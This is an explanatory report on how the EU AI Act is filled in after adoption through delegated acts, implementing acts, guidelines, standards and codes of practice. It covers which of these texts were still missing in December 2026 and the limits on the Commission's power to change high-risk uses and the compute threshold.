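# Delegated acts, implementing acts and codes of practice in AI legislation

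## What are delegated acts, implementing acts, guidelines, standards and codes of practice?

Delegated acts, implementing acts, guidelines, harmonised standards and codes of practice are texts that fill in the details of a European Union law after the EU's legislature has passed it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the acts and the guidelines. Private standards bodies write the standards, and companies, experts and other groups draw up the codes with the Commission's help. Delegated and implementing acts are binding. The other texts are voluntary, although a company that doesn't follow them often has to do more to prove that it complies with the law.

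The EU uses all five instruments in the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A company that sells software for sorting job applications, for example, must manage the risks of its system, use data of adequate quality and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The Act's articles don't specify how much risk management is enough or what an inspector should measure. Others supply those details later, and the details largely determine what the law means for the company in practice.

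### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI according to the risk it poses. It bans nine practices. The list on the European Commission's *AI Act* page includes social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Act's main safety duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if its intended use appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including exam scoring, credit scoring and the CV-sorting software above. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content.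 The Act also covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as large language models. Their providers must document the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If training used more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act places no new duties on most other AI.

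These rules start at different times. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them, mainly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Many summaries still give the 2024 text's dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

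### How the EU passes a regulation

A regulation is the EU's strongest form of ordinary law. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, it is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, without national legislation. The Commission proposes the text, and the European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, must then agree on the same wording. If they cannot agree at first reading, there is a second reading and, if they still disagree, a conciliation committee. If conciliation fails, the proposal is not adopted.

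In practice, the EU institutions often settle a law's wording in private negotiations before anyone votes. For the Digital Omnibus, for example, Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 to adopt a single compromise amendment that reflected what the institutions had already agreed (Council of the European Union, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, published it on 24 July. It took effect three days later instead of after the treaty default of twenty days, in time for the AI Act's general date of application on 2 August.

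The AI Act took about three years, from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to publication in July 2024. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council later added one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the timetable.

A legislature that works at this pace has reason to leave some things for later. According to *The European Union's secondary law*, a summary on the EU's official law database, EUR-Lex, delegation lets Parliament and the Council concentrate on policy direction and stay out of highly technical debates. The Treaty of Lisbon, in force since 2009, introduced the present division into delegated and implementing acts, which Hardacre and Kaeding (2011), in a guide for the European Institute of Public Administration, describe as a significant change to an existing system of delegation. The European Ombudsman,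 who investigates complaints about EU institutions, dates the present system of technical standards to 1985, when the EU adopted a "New Approach" under which product laws contain only essential requirements and harmonised standards supply the technical detail.

### Delegated acts and implementing acts

A delegated act is a binding measure by which the Commission amends or supplements "certain non-essential elements" of a law, in the words of Article 290 of the treaty. Parliament and the Council must grant this power in the law itself and define its objectives, content, scope and duration. They may not delegate the essential elements, which are the political choices that EU law reserves to the legislature, though Article 290 does not define "essential". They can also attach conditions to the power. Under the AI Act, either can veto a delegated act or revoke the power.

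Delegated acts can affect the recruitment-software company more than the other instruments can. Its product is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment, and the Commission can add, alter or remove uses in Annex III by delegated act. It can also change the 10^25 threshold this way. Neither change needs a new vote on the Act.

An implementing act is also binding, but it has a narrower purpose. Member states normally carry out EU law themselves, but where a law needs uniform conditions across the EU, Article 291 of the treaty provides for the Commission to set them. The Council of the European Union's guide *Implementing and delegated acts* states that an implementing act cannot change the main law. Committees of national experts review the drafts, and Parliament and the Council cannot block the final act.

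For example, the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts on how member states set up and run "regulatory sandboxes", so that companies meet much the same arrangements in each country. A sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company can develop and test an AI system before selling it. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027.

### Guidelines

Guidelines are texts in which the Commission explains how it interprets the law. In February 2025, it published separate guidelines on the banned practices and on what counts as an "AI system". The Act also calls for guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples. Companies with borderline products would presumably read these first.

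Guidelines bind neither companies nor courts. RTR's *Companion legislation*, an overview by the Austrian telecoms and media regulator, cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice to show that the Court is free to interpret a law differently. RTR adds that the Commission often commits itself in practice by publishing guidelines. Under Article 99(1) of the Act, member states must also take them into account when they make sure that penalties and other enforcement measures work. A company that departs from the guidelines breaks no rule by doing so, but it should expect to defend that choice to a regulator.

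### Harmonised standards and common specifications

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that one of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not draft the standards. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

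That reference gives the standard its legal effect, the "presumption of conformity", which means that whoever follows the standard is treated as complying with the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since the authorities must show that the product does not comply. Standards are voluntary. The recruitment-software company could design its own method of risk management, but it would then have to prove that the method meets the requirements.

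If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable, and no suitable standard is expected, the Commission may write the technical rules itself, as common specifications adopted by implementing act. Under Article 41 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 41* page, common specifications carry a presumption of conformity, and a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least as good. The *General FAQ* is therefore not quite right to describe the presumption as unique to harmonised standards.

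### Codes of practice

A code of practice is a voluntary text, drawn up under the AI Act with companies and others, on how to meet certain of the Act's duties. There are two so far. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces parts of the Act, published the code for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. The code on marking and labelling AI-generated content followed on 10 June 2026, according to a Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*. (Codes of *conduct* are something else: voluntary promises to apply high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk.)

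A provider of a general-purpose model may use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Article 53(4), on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The European Commission describes a similar arrangement for the labelling code, in which compliance is judged by national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products on sale.

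A code of practice is a weaker way to show compliance than a standard. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Union described codes as having "limited legal effect" and stated that they give no presumption of conformity. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. RTR's overview predates the change and still describes the old power. For the labelling duties, the Commission kept the power to set common rules by implementing act if it judges a code inadequate.

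### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can stop it | Whom it binds | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission | Parliament or the Council, by objecting in time | Everyone to whom the amended or supplemented provision applies | It breaks the AI Act itself and risks the Act's penalties |
| Implementing act | The Commission | In the stricter of two procedures, a committee of member-state experts | Whomever it addresses, which may be companies or only authorities | If the act sets duties for companies, it breaks binding EU law |
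| Common specifications (a special kind of implementing act) | The Commission, after consulting an advisory forum | The same committee | Nobody has to follow them, but departures need a justification | It must show that its own solution is at least equivalent |
| Guidelines | The Commission, with the AI Board of member-state representatives involved | Nobody has a veto, though courts can read the law differently | Nobody outside the Commission | No penalty for that alone, but regulators may hold the Commission's reading against it |
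| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | The Commission can decline to have it cited in the Official Journal, and it then gives no presumption | Nobody | It loses the presumption of conformity and must prove compliance another way |
| Code of practice | Companies, experts and others, with the AI Office steering | Nobody has a veto, but the Commission can find it inadequate | Nobody by law; signatories make a voluntary commitment | It must show other adequate means of compliance |

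The last column omits differences in what firms can afford. A large developer of language models can pay lawyers and engineers to defend its own method, but a small firm that sells one product may only be able to afford to follow the standard, even though the standard is formally voluntary.

### The case for delegating and the case against

The case for these instruments rests mostly on speed and expertise. According to EUR-Lex's glossary entry *Delegated acts*, the EU typically uses delegated acts to keep laws and their annexes in step with technical and scientific progress. AI moves faster than most subjects the EU regulates. A computing threshold that made sense in 2024 may catch the wrong models a few years later, and the Commission can change it without reopening the whole Act. Expertise matters too, since few members of a parliament could specify a robustness test. The European Commission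 has defended the Act's design on similar grounds, saying that the law sets the results companies must achieve, while standards and codes supply technical solutions that can adapt to different uses.

Critics object that these instruments let unelected people make important decisions, and that elected politicians have little control over them. Parliament can reject a delegated act but cannot amend it, and it cannot veto the other instruments. Some lawyers think the treaty is at fault. *Rethinking the constitutional architecture of EU executive rulemaking*, a law article, proposes giving both Parliament and the Council a veto over the Commission's rule-making and giving the public a part in it.

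Much of the disagreement is about how technical the questions treated as technical really are. For example, a standard on data quality for recruitment software may have to set how large a gap in results between men and women is tolerable. An engineer can measure the gap, but deciding how much of it to accept seems largely political.

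## How much of the AI Act was left to be filled in later, and how much is still missing?

The simplest way to measure how much a law leaves open is to count the later texts it calls for. Several people have done this for the AI Act, and their totals differ widely.

### Why the counts differ

The most thorough count comes from Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who followed the negotiations on the Act. He had heard conflicting figures, so he read the 2024 text and listed every task it gives the Commission. His total in *The AI Act* is 130. Of these, 39 are texts that the Commission may or must write, request or help others to write: eight delegated acts, nine implementing acts, nine guidelines, eight templates or benchmarks, two codes of practice, two kinds of code of conduct and one request for standards. The other 91 are jobs such as appointing experts, supervising providers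 and reviewing the law.

Commission officials had said on panels that they had to draft about 70 delegated and implementing acts. Zenner found 17 but thought their figure was not far off, which makes sense only if the officials were also counting other work. They may have meant something like his 39 texts plus the 39 tasks he lists for setting up the Act's institutions, which total 78. But the figure is second-hand and has no breakdown, so it shows little more than that the Commission expected a lot of drafting.

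People who count the same powers get different totals because they group them differently. In 2024, Article 97 listed 12 provisions that let the Commission adopt delegated acts. Zenner groups them by article and counts eight. RTR, the Austrian regulator, groups some of them and counts ten. For implementing acts, Zenner counts nine and the Portuguese government's list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, has eleven. The Portuguese list includes the act that sets up a panel of scientific experts, which Zenner puts among the institutional tasks, and it splits one of his entries in two. Zenner also counts nine guidelines, but lists them in four entries, one of which covers six topics.

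These counts differ because the Act has no natural units to count, and none of them is mistaken. The list can also grow. VDE's *Overview of EU AI Act documents*, kept by a German engineering association, counts 11 guidelines that the Commission would develop in 2026 alone, more than Zenner found in the whole Act. The Commission can also publish guidelines that the Act does not specifically require, as it did in July 2025 for providers of general-purpose models.

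### What the 2026 amendment added and removed

The European Union's 2026 amendment raised the number of provisions listed in Article 97 from 12 to 14. The new Article 2(13) concerns AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Where such a law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, some of the AI Act's duties may be limited, and the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties and for which products. The new power in Article 30(2) is minor by comparison and lets the Commission update a list of 22 codes that describe which kinds of AI system an outside testing body is competent to check.

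One large delegation is not in Article 97, so it is left out of a count of the AI Act's own powers. The amendment took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements for makers of AI-controlled machines into the EU's separate machinery regulation, through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment also removed three implementing powers. Two, in Articles 50(7) and 56(6), let the Commission approve codes of practice. The third, in Article 72(3), let it impose a template for the plan by which a provider monitors a high-risk system after sale. But the Commission keeps its fallback power over labelling, and it must still publish a monitoring template, now as part of non-binding guidance. It also gained a new implementing power, in Article 75d(3), over access to case files in AI Office investigations. By the Portuguese method of counting,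 the number of implementing powers fell from eleven to ten.

The amendment calls for further guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws, practical examples of how companies can train their staff, and a new request to the standards bodies. The EU presented the amendment as a simplification, and it may be one for companies, but it gives the Commission more to write than before.

### A better test than counting

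Counting the texts gives each the same weight, but their effects can differ greatly. With one short delegated act, the Commission could raise the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. Models between the two figures would then no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and their providers would no longer have to assess and reduce that risk unless the Commission designated the models individually. Ten new templates, by contrast, would only change the forms that the same companies fill in.

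Counting legal powers can also overstate or understate what is missing. Many delegated powers are options that the Commission may never need, since the Act can operate with its present list of high-risk uses, so counting them as gaps overstates the total. The count also leaves out some of the largest gaps, which are single words such as "appropriate" or "adequate" in the requirements of several articles.

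The open points differ in whether they decide who the Act covers, what companies must do, or only how they report it. Six of the 14 provisions in Article 97 decide who is covered. They let the Commission change the list of high-risk uses, the exceptions to that list, and the criteria for systemic risk, including the threshold. Three decide what companies must do: Article 2(13) and two provisions on how companies check that a system complies, one of which lets the Commission require an outside check where companies now check themselves. The remaining five concern paperwork, such as the contents of the technical documentation or the codes for testing bodies.

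The sorting is rough. Inspectors rely on a company's documentation, so a rule on what to document can affect how well the duties work. But the sorting gives a better idea of the Commission's discretion than the number 14 does, and the provisions on who is covered matter most.

### What exists and what is missing in December 2026

The Luxembourg law firm Arendt keeps a calendar of the Act's later texts and marks each one as it appears. Texts still unmarked in late November 2026 are probably outstanding. The table combines that calendar with dates from the amended Act and the other lists above.

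| Text | Article | Due | State in December 2026 | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on banned practices | 96(1)(b) | No date | Delivered February 2025 | What companies must do |
| Guidelines on the definition of an AI system | 96(1)(f) | No date | Delivered February 2025 | Who is covered |
| Implementing act on the scientific panel | 68(1) | No date | Delivered March 2025 | How the EU enforces |
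| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 56 | 2 May 2025 | Delivered July 2025, ten weeks late | What companies must do |
| Template for the summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | No date | Delivered July 2025 | How they report |
| Code of practice on AI-generated content | 50(7) | 2 August 2026 | Delivered June 2026 | What companies must do |
| Guidelines on transparency duties | 96(1)(d) | No date | Delivered July 2026 | What companies must do |
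| Implementing acts on evaluating general-purpose models and fining their providers | 92(6), 101(6) | No date | Delivered July 2026, as one regulation | How the EU enforces |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | 73(7) | 2 August 2025 | Late, no final text | How they report |
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | 40 | August 2025, after an extension | Late, one published in October 2026 | What companies must do |
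| Guidelines on high-risk classification | 6(5) | 2 February 2026 | Late, draft since May 2026 | Who is covered |
| Post-market monitoring template | 72(3) | 2 February 2026, now 2 September 2027 | Missed as an implementing act, now due as guidance | How they report |
| Implementing act on sandboxes | 58(1) | No date, but sandboxes must run by 2 August 2027 | Draft only | How testing schemes work |
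| Implementing act on real-world testing plans | 60(1) | No date | No final text | How testing schemes work |
| Guidelines on the high-risk duties | 96(1)(a) | No date | No final text | What companies must do |
| Guidelines on "substantial modification" | 96(1)(c) | No date | No final text | Who is covered |
| Guidelines on overlap with other EU laws | 96(1)(e) | No date | No final text | What companies must do |
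| Guidelines on combining the Act with product laws (added 2026) | 96(1)(g) | 1 August 2027 | Not yet due | What companies must do |
| Delegated acts limiting duplicate duties (added 2026) | 2(13) | 2 August 2027 | Not yet due | What companies must do |
| Delegated acts on codes for testing bodies (added 2026) | 30(2) | Optional | Unused | Paperwork |
| The 12 older delegated powers | Various | Mostly optional | Unused | Mixed, see above |
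| Common specifications | 41 | Optional | Unused | What companies must do |
| Standards for general-purpose models | 40 | No date | No request issued by October 2026 | What companies must do |
| Approval of codes of practice | 50(7), 56(6) | Optional | Power removed in 2026 | Whether a code applies across the EU |

The finished texts mostly cover the parts of the Act that already apply: the bans, general-purpose models and the labelling of AI-generated content. Even for these, the Commission published its guidelines on the bans two days after the bans took effect, and its guidelines on transparency only 13 days before the transparency duties did. The only two binding texts on the list are regulations about the Commission's own work. One sets up its panel of experts, and the other governs how it evaluates models and fines their providers. According to Arendt's record, no later binding text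 yet imposes obligations on companies.

Almost everything left to be filled in for high-risk systems is still missing. The European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the rest. The guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due on 2 February 2026. The European Commission released its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for consultation in May. The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned, and by late November the Commission had not adopted a final version.

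*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that those draft guidelines cover only classification and that guidance on the duties themselves is to follow. The Portuguese list shows guidance on the duties as already out for consultation until 23 June 2026. That was the original closing date for the classification draft, so the entry is probably a mix-up of the two. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal for public administrations, had also announced that guidance on the high-risk requirements would come in 2026.

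The implementing act that is to set common rules for regulatory sandboxes is in a similar position. The EU's data protection supervisor commented on a draft in March (EDPS, 2026), but the Commission had not adopted the act by 1 April. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published that day, warned that companies might choose the countries with the least strict sandboxes. National authorities now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than under the 2024 text, but they have to start designing them before then.

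No company is breaking a high-risk rule today for lack of a standard, and the first of the postponed duties are still a year away. A year may be enough to adjust a system that already works well, but it is short for a company that must first learn whether its product is high-risk and then redesign it to meet a standard that doesn't exist yet.

### One example: how accurate must a CV-sorting tool be?

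Article 15 requires a high-risk system, such as the CV-sorting software in the earlier example, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use, but the Act doesn't specify a minimum score or a metric.

The choice of metric matters because a tool that rejects everyone can be as accurate as one that finds most of the good candidates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications come from people a careful recruiter would want to interview. Tool A shortlists 60 people, including 30 of those 50. It misses 20 good candidates and lets through 30 weak ones, so it makes 50 errors and is 95% accurate. Tool B rejects everyone, so it also makes 50 errors and is 95% accurate. The share of good candidates found is 60% for A and zero for B.

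Even that depends on who decides which candidates are good. If past hiring decisions are the standard, a tool can score well by repeating the recruiters' mistakes. The Act leaves the choice of benchmark, metric and acceptable score for later.

The company first needs to know whether its tool is high-risk, because the Act makes exceptions for some minor uses, such as narrow procedural tasks. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify for an exception, but one that profiles applicants does not. The classification guidelines, which are supposed to explain the distinction with practical examples, are still a draft. The Commission could also change the exceptions by delegated act.

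A tool that the company put on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030. The company therefore needs to know which updates count as significant changes, but the Commission has yet to publish its guidelines on the closely related term "substantial modification".

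If the tool is covered, the next question is what "appropriate" means for it. No delegated act can supply the answer, since Article 97 gives the Commission no power over Article 15, and the new power in Article 2(13) concerns only AI in regulated products. That leaves the following texts:

- Guidelines on the high-risk duties could explain what a provider should weigh, such as the cost of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. The Commission has published none.
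- A harmonised standard on accuracy, one of the ten that the Commission requested, should say how to test and which metrics suit which kind of system. It is still in development. It may well describe methods and leave the level to the provider, because no single figure would suit both a CV tool and a medical scanner.
- Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy. "Encourage" is a weak duty, and it has no deadline.
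- Common specifications are the fallback if no standard arrives, and the Commission has adopted none.

The published standard on quality management helps only indirectly, because it covers how the company organises its work, and good organisation doesn't guarantee an accurate product. Codes of practice don't cover the tool, although the code for general-purpose models may apply to a language model inside it.

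Reporting is the easiest layer. The Act already sets out what the technical documentation must contain, and a small company may use a simplified form that the Commission has to provide. From September 2027 the company should also have a template for its plan for checking whether the tool stays accurate after sale. The form and the template will save time, but they don't help with the level of accuracy.

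For recruitment tools, the company checks its own compliance before selling, so it will be the first to decide whether its figure is high enough. A national authority, or the AI Office if the company built the tool on its own general-purpose model, may disagree later. If the dispute goes to court, the guidelines will not bind the judges' interpretation of "appropriate". The later texts will narrow the range of defensible answers, but they probably won't replace the judgment altogether. Perhaps they shouldn't, since a fixed percentage would be too strict for some jobs and too lax for others.

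### How this compares with medical devices

The AI Act is not unusual among EU product laws in leaving so much for later. One estimate put the number of later acts under the EU's two 2017 medical device regulations, one on devices and one on diagnostic tests, at 118. For the AI Act, Zenner's count is 39 texts, the Commission's figure is 70, and Zenner's full list has 130 tasks. Without knowing what the 118 includes, one can conclude only that the AI Act's volume isn't extraordinary.

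Part of the difference comes from whether the drafters put details in the law itself or left them to a later act. For medical devices, the Commission listed the codes for testing bodies in a 2017 implementing act. The 2026 amendment put the equivalent list for AI into the Act itself, as Annex XIV. The two lists have much the same content, but the medical device list adds one to the medical device total, while the AI list adds nothing to the AI total until the Commission changes it.

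Late preparation can delay a law more than once, as the medical device rules also show. The EU moved their main starting date from 2020 to 2021 because of the pandemic. It later gave many existing devices until 2027 or 2028, largely because too few testing bodies were ready. The AI Act has had one postponement so far.

AI software that reads X-ray images usually needs an outside check under the medical device rules, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act, so its maker will have to follow both laws. The AI Board and its medical device counterpart have already published joint guidance on how the two fit together, according to VDE. The delegated acts due in August 2027 may spare such firms some of the duplication, if the Commission finds that the medical device rules protect patients at least as well as the AI Act does.

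## What can the Commission change by delegated act, and where must it stop?

The Commission can change which AI systems and models the AI Act's stricter rules cover, within limits, but it can't ban a new practice or add a new sector to the high-risk list. Arendt's calendar showed no delegated act under the Act by late November 2026. Nobody has yet tested the limits on AI, so they have to be inferred from the Act itself and from court rulings on other EU laws.

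### From draft to binding law

All 14 delegated powers follow one procedure, which the European Commission's *Article 97* page gives in its amended form:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state. They advise and cannot block the act. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time and may send their own experts to the meetings.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council simultaneously.
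3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.
4. If either objects, the act fails. Otherwise it enters into force.

Under Article 290 of the treaty, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, so abstentions and absences in effect help the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority. Because it is not voting on a Commission proposal, the higher threshold applies, which is 72% of member states (20 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

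These thresholds are higher than those for passing a law. At first reading, Parliament can adopt a law by a simple majority of the votes cast, and the Council normally needs 15 member states with 65% of the population. A delegated act needs no votes in favour from outside the Commission, and it can take effect even if 360 members of Parliament and 19 governments oppose it. The high thresholds for a veto are probably one reason vetoes are rare across EU law.

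Parliament or the Council can also revoke a power at any time, by the same majorities as for an objection. This does not affect delegated acts already in force. To undo one of those, the legislature would have to pass a law or persuade the Commission to adopt a new act. The powers granted in 2024 run for five years, until the end of July 2029, and the two added in 2026 run until July 2031. The Commission must report on its use of each power at least nine months before the term ends. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end.

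### Adding or removing a high-risk use

Article 7 gives the Commission its power with the widest effect on companies, which is to amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission can add or modify a use only if the system is intended for one of the eight areas Annex III already lists, such as education or employment, and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of systems already on the list. The Commission compares these risks using eleven criteria, including how much harm the use has already caused, whether people can opt out, and whether a bad outcome is easy to reverse.

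Suppose a company sells landlords a tool that scores people who apply to rent a flat. Annex III doesn't name such tools, although one that rates applicants' creditworthiness may already count as credit scoring. To add tenant scoring, the Commission would first have to place it in one of the annex's areas. The obvious candidate is the fifth, on access to essential private and public services. The Commission could argue that housing is an essential service. Landlords could reply that the present entries in that area cover public benefits, credit, insurance and emergency calls, and that renting out flats is a different kind of business.

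The Commission would then compare the risks of tenant scoring with those of a listed high-risk use, and credit scoring looks like the natural choice. Applicants depend on the score, and they can't avoid it if most landlords in a city use the same tool. The landlord has more power than the applicant, and a wrong refusal is hard to reverse once somebody else has moved in. The Commission would also have to weigh the benefits, such as faster lettings, and the existing protection under EU data protection and anti-discrimination law. If it found the risks equivalent, it could adopt the act. The vendor would then owe the same duties as the maker of CV-sorting software, including an "appropriate" level of accuracy, although neither Parliament nor the Council had voted on tenant scoring.

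The comparison is less strict than it looks, because Article 7 doesn't specify which of the listed uses the new one must match in risk. Annex III covers both software that watches for cheating in exams and software that helps to assess asylum claims. If a new use only has to be as risky as the least risky entry, the test is fairly easy to meet, and each addition near that level of risk could justify another.

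Removing a use is harder. The Commission must show that the system no longer poses any significant risk and that the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The words "no longer" suggest that something must have changed since the legislature listed the use, and that reassessing the same facts wouldn't be enough. The Commission may be able to avoid these conditions, since it can also "modify" an entry under the rules for additions. It could, for example, narrow the credit scoring entry to loans above a certain size. The narrowed entry would meet the test for modification, but systems used for smaller loans would lose their high-risk status without passing the test for removal. A court would probably look at the effect and apply the stricter test, though the wording is open to argument.

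Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for fixing its risk categories in advance, with little empirical evidence and no proper weighing of risks against benefits. He sees delegated acts as one way to correct this. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the paper, but Ebers doesn't simply argue for fewer rules. He finds too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. Article 7 partly meets his complaint, because its criteria include both documented harm and likely benefits. The power would still be of limited help for deregulation, because an AI use with large benefits and a significant remaining risk has to stay on the list.

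It is also unclear when the Commission may start amending Annex III. Article 7 belongs to the part of the Act that the 2026 amendment postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The only exception in that part is for the guidelines on classification, which implies that the power to change the list has to wait. But the power's five-year term has been running since August 2024, so if the Commission does have to wait, it will have 20 months left in the first term. In the meantime, it must assess every year whether Annex III needs amending (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #15*, 2024).

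### Changing the exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions (European Commission, *Article 6*). The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

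The Commission can rewrite these conditions in either direction, but on different terms:

- It *may* add or modify a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk (Article 6(6)).
- It *must* delete a condition if there is equally solid evidence that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection (Article 6(7)).

No change may lower the overall level of protection, and every change must be consistent with any additions to Annex III (Article 6(8)).

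The most important limit for the maker of CV software is that the Commission cannot change the rule that profiling always makes a listed system high-risk. That rule is in a separate subparagraph from the four conditions, and the Commission's power covers only the conditions. The Commission therefore could not exempt a tool that builds profiles of applicants in order to rank them, unless it removed or narrowed the listed recruitment use under Article 7.

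Article 43(6) also affects the same company, because it lets the Commission require an outside body to check systems that their makers now check themselves, including recruitment tools. The Commission must take into account how well self-checking works and whether enough testing bodies exist. The substantive requirements would stay the same, but the company could no longer rely on its own assessment of its accuracy figure.

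### Moving the compute threshold

Under Article 51 (European Commission, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and a model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have them. The Commission must amend the thresholds, and add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission says it could change the number or add new thresholds.

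The effect of raising the threshold to 10^26 is easiest to see with three imaginary models.

| Training computation | With a threshold of 10^25 | With a threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | No presumption, but the Commission can designate the model | The same |
| 4 × 10^25 | The Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider must argue otherwise | No presumption, but the Commission can designate the model |
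| 3 × 10^26 | The Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider must argue otherwise | The same |

Only the middle model changes position, and the main effect is to shift the burden of proof from its provider to the Commission. At present, the provider must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties unless it can rebut the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider can do this by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it doesn't present a systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. With the higher threshold, Article 52(4), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, would still let the Commission designate the model using criteria in Annex XIII, such as its capabilities and number of users, but the Commission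 would need staff and evidence to make the case. The Commission can also amend those criteria by delegated act.

Whether the Commission may raise the threshold depends on what "state of the art" requires. Article 51(3) gives two examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the most advanced models. The Act's definitions support that aim, because they describe high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, a model could become more dangerous in absolute terms and still drop out of the category because others had overtaken it.

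The Commission has at least considered changing the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note, seen by the regulatory news service MLex, that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria and to energy reporting. The review had produced no delegated act by early December 2026. Even if the Commission adopted one that month, the objection period would run until March 2027 unless Parliament and the Council cleared it early.

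### What the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to write

Most of the older powers are optional or depend on a change in the evidence, but the 2026 amendment added two tasks that the Commission must carry out by a fixed date.

Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where the safety law for a product such as a toy, lift or medical device protects people well enough that parts of the AI Act need not apply. The Commission can limit only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which cover matters such as risk management, data quality and the duties of importers. It must set the conditions and scope of each limitation, and no limitation may reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

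A maker of AI software for reading X-rays can probably hope for relief on risk management, which medical device law already requires. Relief on data quality looks harder to get, because the AI Act's rules on training data partly aim to prevent discrimination, while product-safety laws mostly deal with physical harm. If the Commission adopts the act on the last permitted day, the objection period will end in early November 2027, or in early February 2028 if it is extended. The duties start on 2 August 2028, so makers would have only six to nine months to adjust.

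Machinery is treated differently because the 2026 amendment moved it from Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where only the classification rule and a few other provisions apply. Delegated acts are to fill the gap in the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and their level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to these acts, extendable by two, compared with three months, extendable by three, under the AI Act.

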